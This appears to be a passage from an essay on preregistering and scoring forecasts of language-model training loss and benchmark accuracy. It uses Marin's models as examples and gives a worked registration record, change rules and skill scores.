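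A small percentage change in loss can correspond to a much larger percentage change in compute. If 1.5 of the 2.252 is irreducible and the rest shrinks with compute at an exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss by 1% would take about 22% more compute. The error is also up to five times as large as Delphi's 0.2%, though Marin was forecasting a new architecture.

The word "beat" suits a training recipe but not a forecast. A lower loss is good for the developer, but a loss far below the forecast is as much a forecasting error as one far above it. The record should give the signed error, so that readers can see whether a team's loss forecasts are always too high.

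Marin's next registered forecast was for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, describes the forecast in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) as a score on the benchmark Paloma, extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. Paloma measures loss on text from many sources, so this was again a forecast of loss, not accuracy. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model as it trained.

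*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records that the team changed the data mixture twice during the run and extended the context twice. The context, which is the amount of text the model can read at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Training finished on November 5. Changing the mixture makes the training loss hard to interpret because some text is easier to predict. Dial notes that Snowball, another Marin model, trained on more code, so its loss can't be compared directly with the 129-billion-parameter model's. Measuring loss on a fixed text such as Paloma removes this problem, although a mixture that resembles the fixed text will still look better than it is.

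A lower bound is hard to score, because any sufficiently pessimistic number would hold. Gneiting's theory suggests registering the bound as a quantile. A developer could state a loss that the run has a 95% chance of staying below. If the bound is 2.00 and the loss turns out to be 2.05, the quantile penalty is 0.0475. If the loss is 1.95, the penalty is only 0.0025, but it grows as the bound gets looser, so an overly safe bound is penalized too.

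Registering a loss forecast commits the developer to one number on one text, so nobody can refit the scaling law afterward and present the fit as a forecast. It doesn't commit the developer to any benchmark scores, which Marin forecasts separately for Delphi. Snowball also came within 1% of its loss target, but the accuracy of that forecast doesn't depend on how the model compares with others on benchmarks. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) uses benchmarks to place the post-trained model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

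A registered loss forecast still helps explain a disappointing benchmark score. If the loss came out as forecast, the training run probably went to plan, and the developer should look for the fault in the data or in the assumed link from loss to accuracy.

Feuer also compares Snowball's base model with an earlier Marin model, using the list of tests published with that earlier model. Reusing an old list is an easy safeguard against outcome switching, because nobody could have chosen it to favor the new model.

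Public forecasts may also affect which model a team builds. Dial explains that the stability of the earlier runs was a reason not to depart far from their design, and that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team trusts the architecture to scale predictably. That caution makes sense for a first run at a new size, but a team that cared too much about its forecasting record could reject a better design because the design's loss was harder to predict.

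### A record for one run

The record below is for the invented model in the worked two-stage forecast, which has 7 billion parameters and is trained on 4 trillion tokens. The loss interval allows for an error of about 6%, similar to the error Bhagia and colleagues saw on their large models. This interval converts to an accuracy of 64% to 73%, and allowing for an error of 4 percentage points in the curve from loss to accuracy widens the range to 62% to 75%.

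| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target metric | Accuracy on version 1 of a four-option benchmark, cloze format, base model, mean of the last five checkpoints |
| Proxy metric | Bits-per-byte on the right answers |
| Link | S-shaped curve from bits-per-byte to accuracy, with its constants and code |
| Fitting data | Sixteen ladder models from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a list of excluded runs |
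| Proxy forecast | Median 0.744; 80% interval 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Target forecast | Median 69%; 80% interval 62% to 75% |
| Scoring | Absolute error in points for the median; interval score for the interval |
| Decision served | Pay for the run if the chance of scoring above 60% is at least 90% |
| Registration | Public, dated, and before the first training step |

The interval score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The forecast would score 13 if accuracy were 66%, and 13 + 10 × 3 = 43 if accuracy were 59%, which is three points below the interval. The forecaster can't gain by publishing a very wide interval, because the width counts against the forecaster.

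The record should include the decision because it determines which errors matter. Here the forecast gives only a 10% chance of a score below 62%, so the developer should pay for the run. A result of 75% would miss the median by 6 points but would not make that decision look wrong.

The record also needs rules for changes.

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| The owner corrects or removes questions | Score the original forecast on version 1; register another for the new version before testing the large model on it |
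| Nobody can run version 1 anymore | Annul the accuracy forecast and list it as annulled; still score the loss forecast if the answers survive |
| The team plans a longer or shorter run before training starts | Put the new number of tokens into the registered formula, without refitting it |
| The team changes the data or context length midway | Score a registered mid-run loss at the last checkpoint before the change; register a new forecast for the finished model |
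| The developer prefers a different metric | Publish both metrics; judge the original forecast by accuracy |

A scaling law fitted to finished models would predict too low a loss for a model halfway through its run, because developers usually lower the learning rate over a run and loss falls faster as they do. The forecaster should instead fit a separate law to the ladder models' losses at the same fraction of their own runs.

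### Scoring both versions over an overlap

When a forecast's benchmark or metric changes, developers can measure every ladder model and the large model on both the old and new versions. Weather services do something similar when they replace a thermometer, running the old and new instruments side by side for a while.

Suppose the owner corrects the invented benchmark halfway through the run. The developer leaves the original forecast alone, scores the ladder on the corrected version, and registers a second forecast. For a baseline, the developer uses the score of the company's previous model on each version. The skill of a forecast is then

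skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

with both errors taken as absolute values. A skill of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a skill of 0 is no better than assuming that the new model will match the old one.

| | Version 1 | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast registered | Before training | Halfway through |
| Forecast | 69% | 74% |
| Previous model's score | 56% | 62% |
| Large model's score | 66% | 75% |
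| Forecast error | 3 points | 1 point |
| Baseline error | 10 points | 13 points |
| Skill | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Comparing the original forecast of 69% with the corrected score of 75% would make the forecast seem 6 points too low. It was 3 points too high when compared with the original score of 66%, which the correction then raised by 9 points.

The second forecast did better, but the developer made it with extra evidence from half the training run. To test whether the corrected version is easier to forecast, the developer can apply the registered method to it using only the models that existed before training. If that gives 71%, the error is 4 points and the skill is 0.69, so the correction made no real difference and the improvement came from forecasting later. The developer has to keep every choice as registered, because everyone already knows the result.

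The same table works when the new variable is the probability of the right answer instead of a corrected accuracy. The errors are then in different units, but skill has no units, so the developer can still compare how well each variable was forecast. If skill is high for the probability but low for accuracy, the developer can predict the new metric, but the decision to pay for the run still depended on whether accuracy would exceed 60%.
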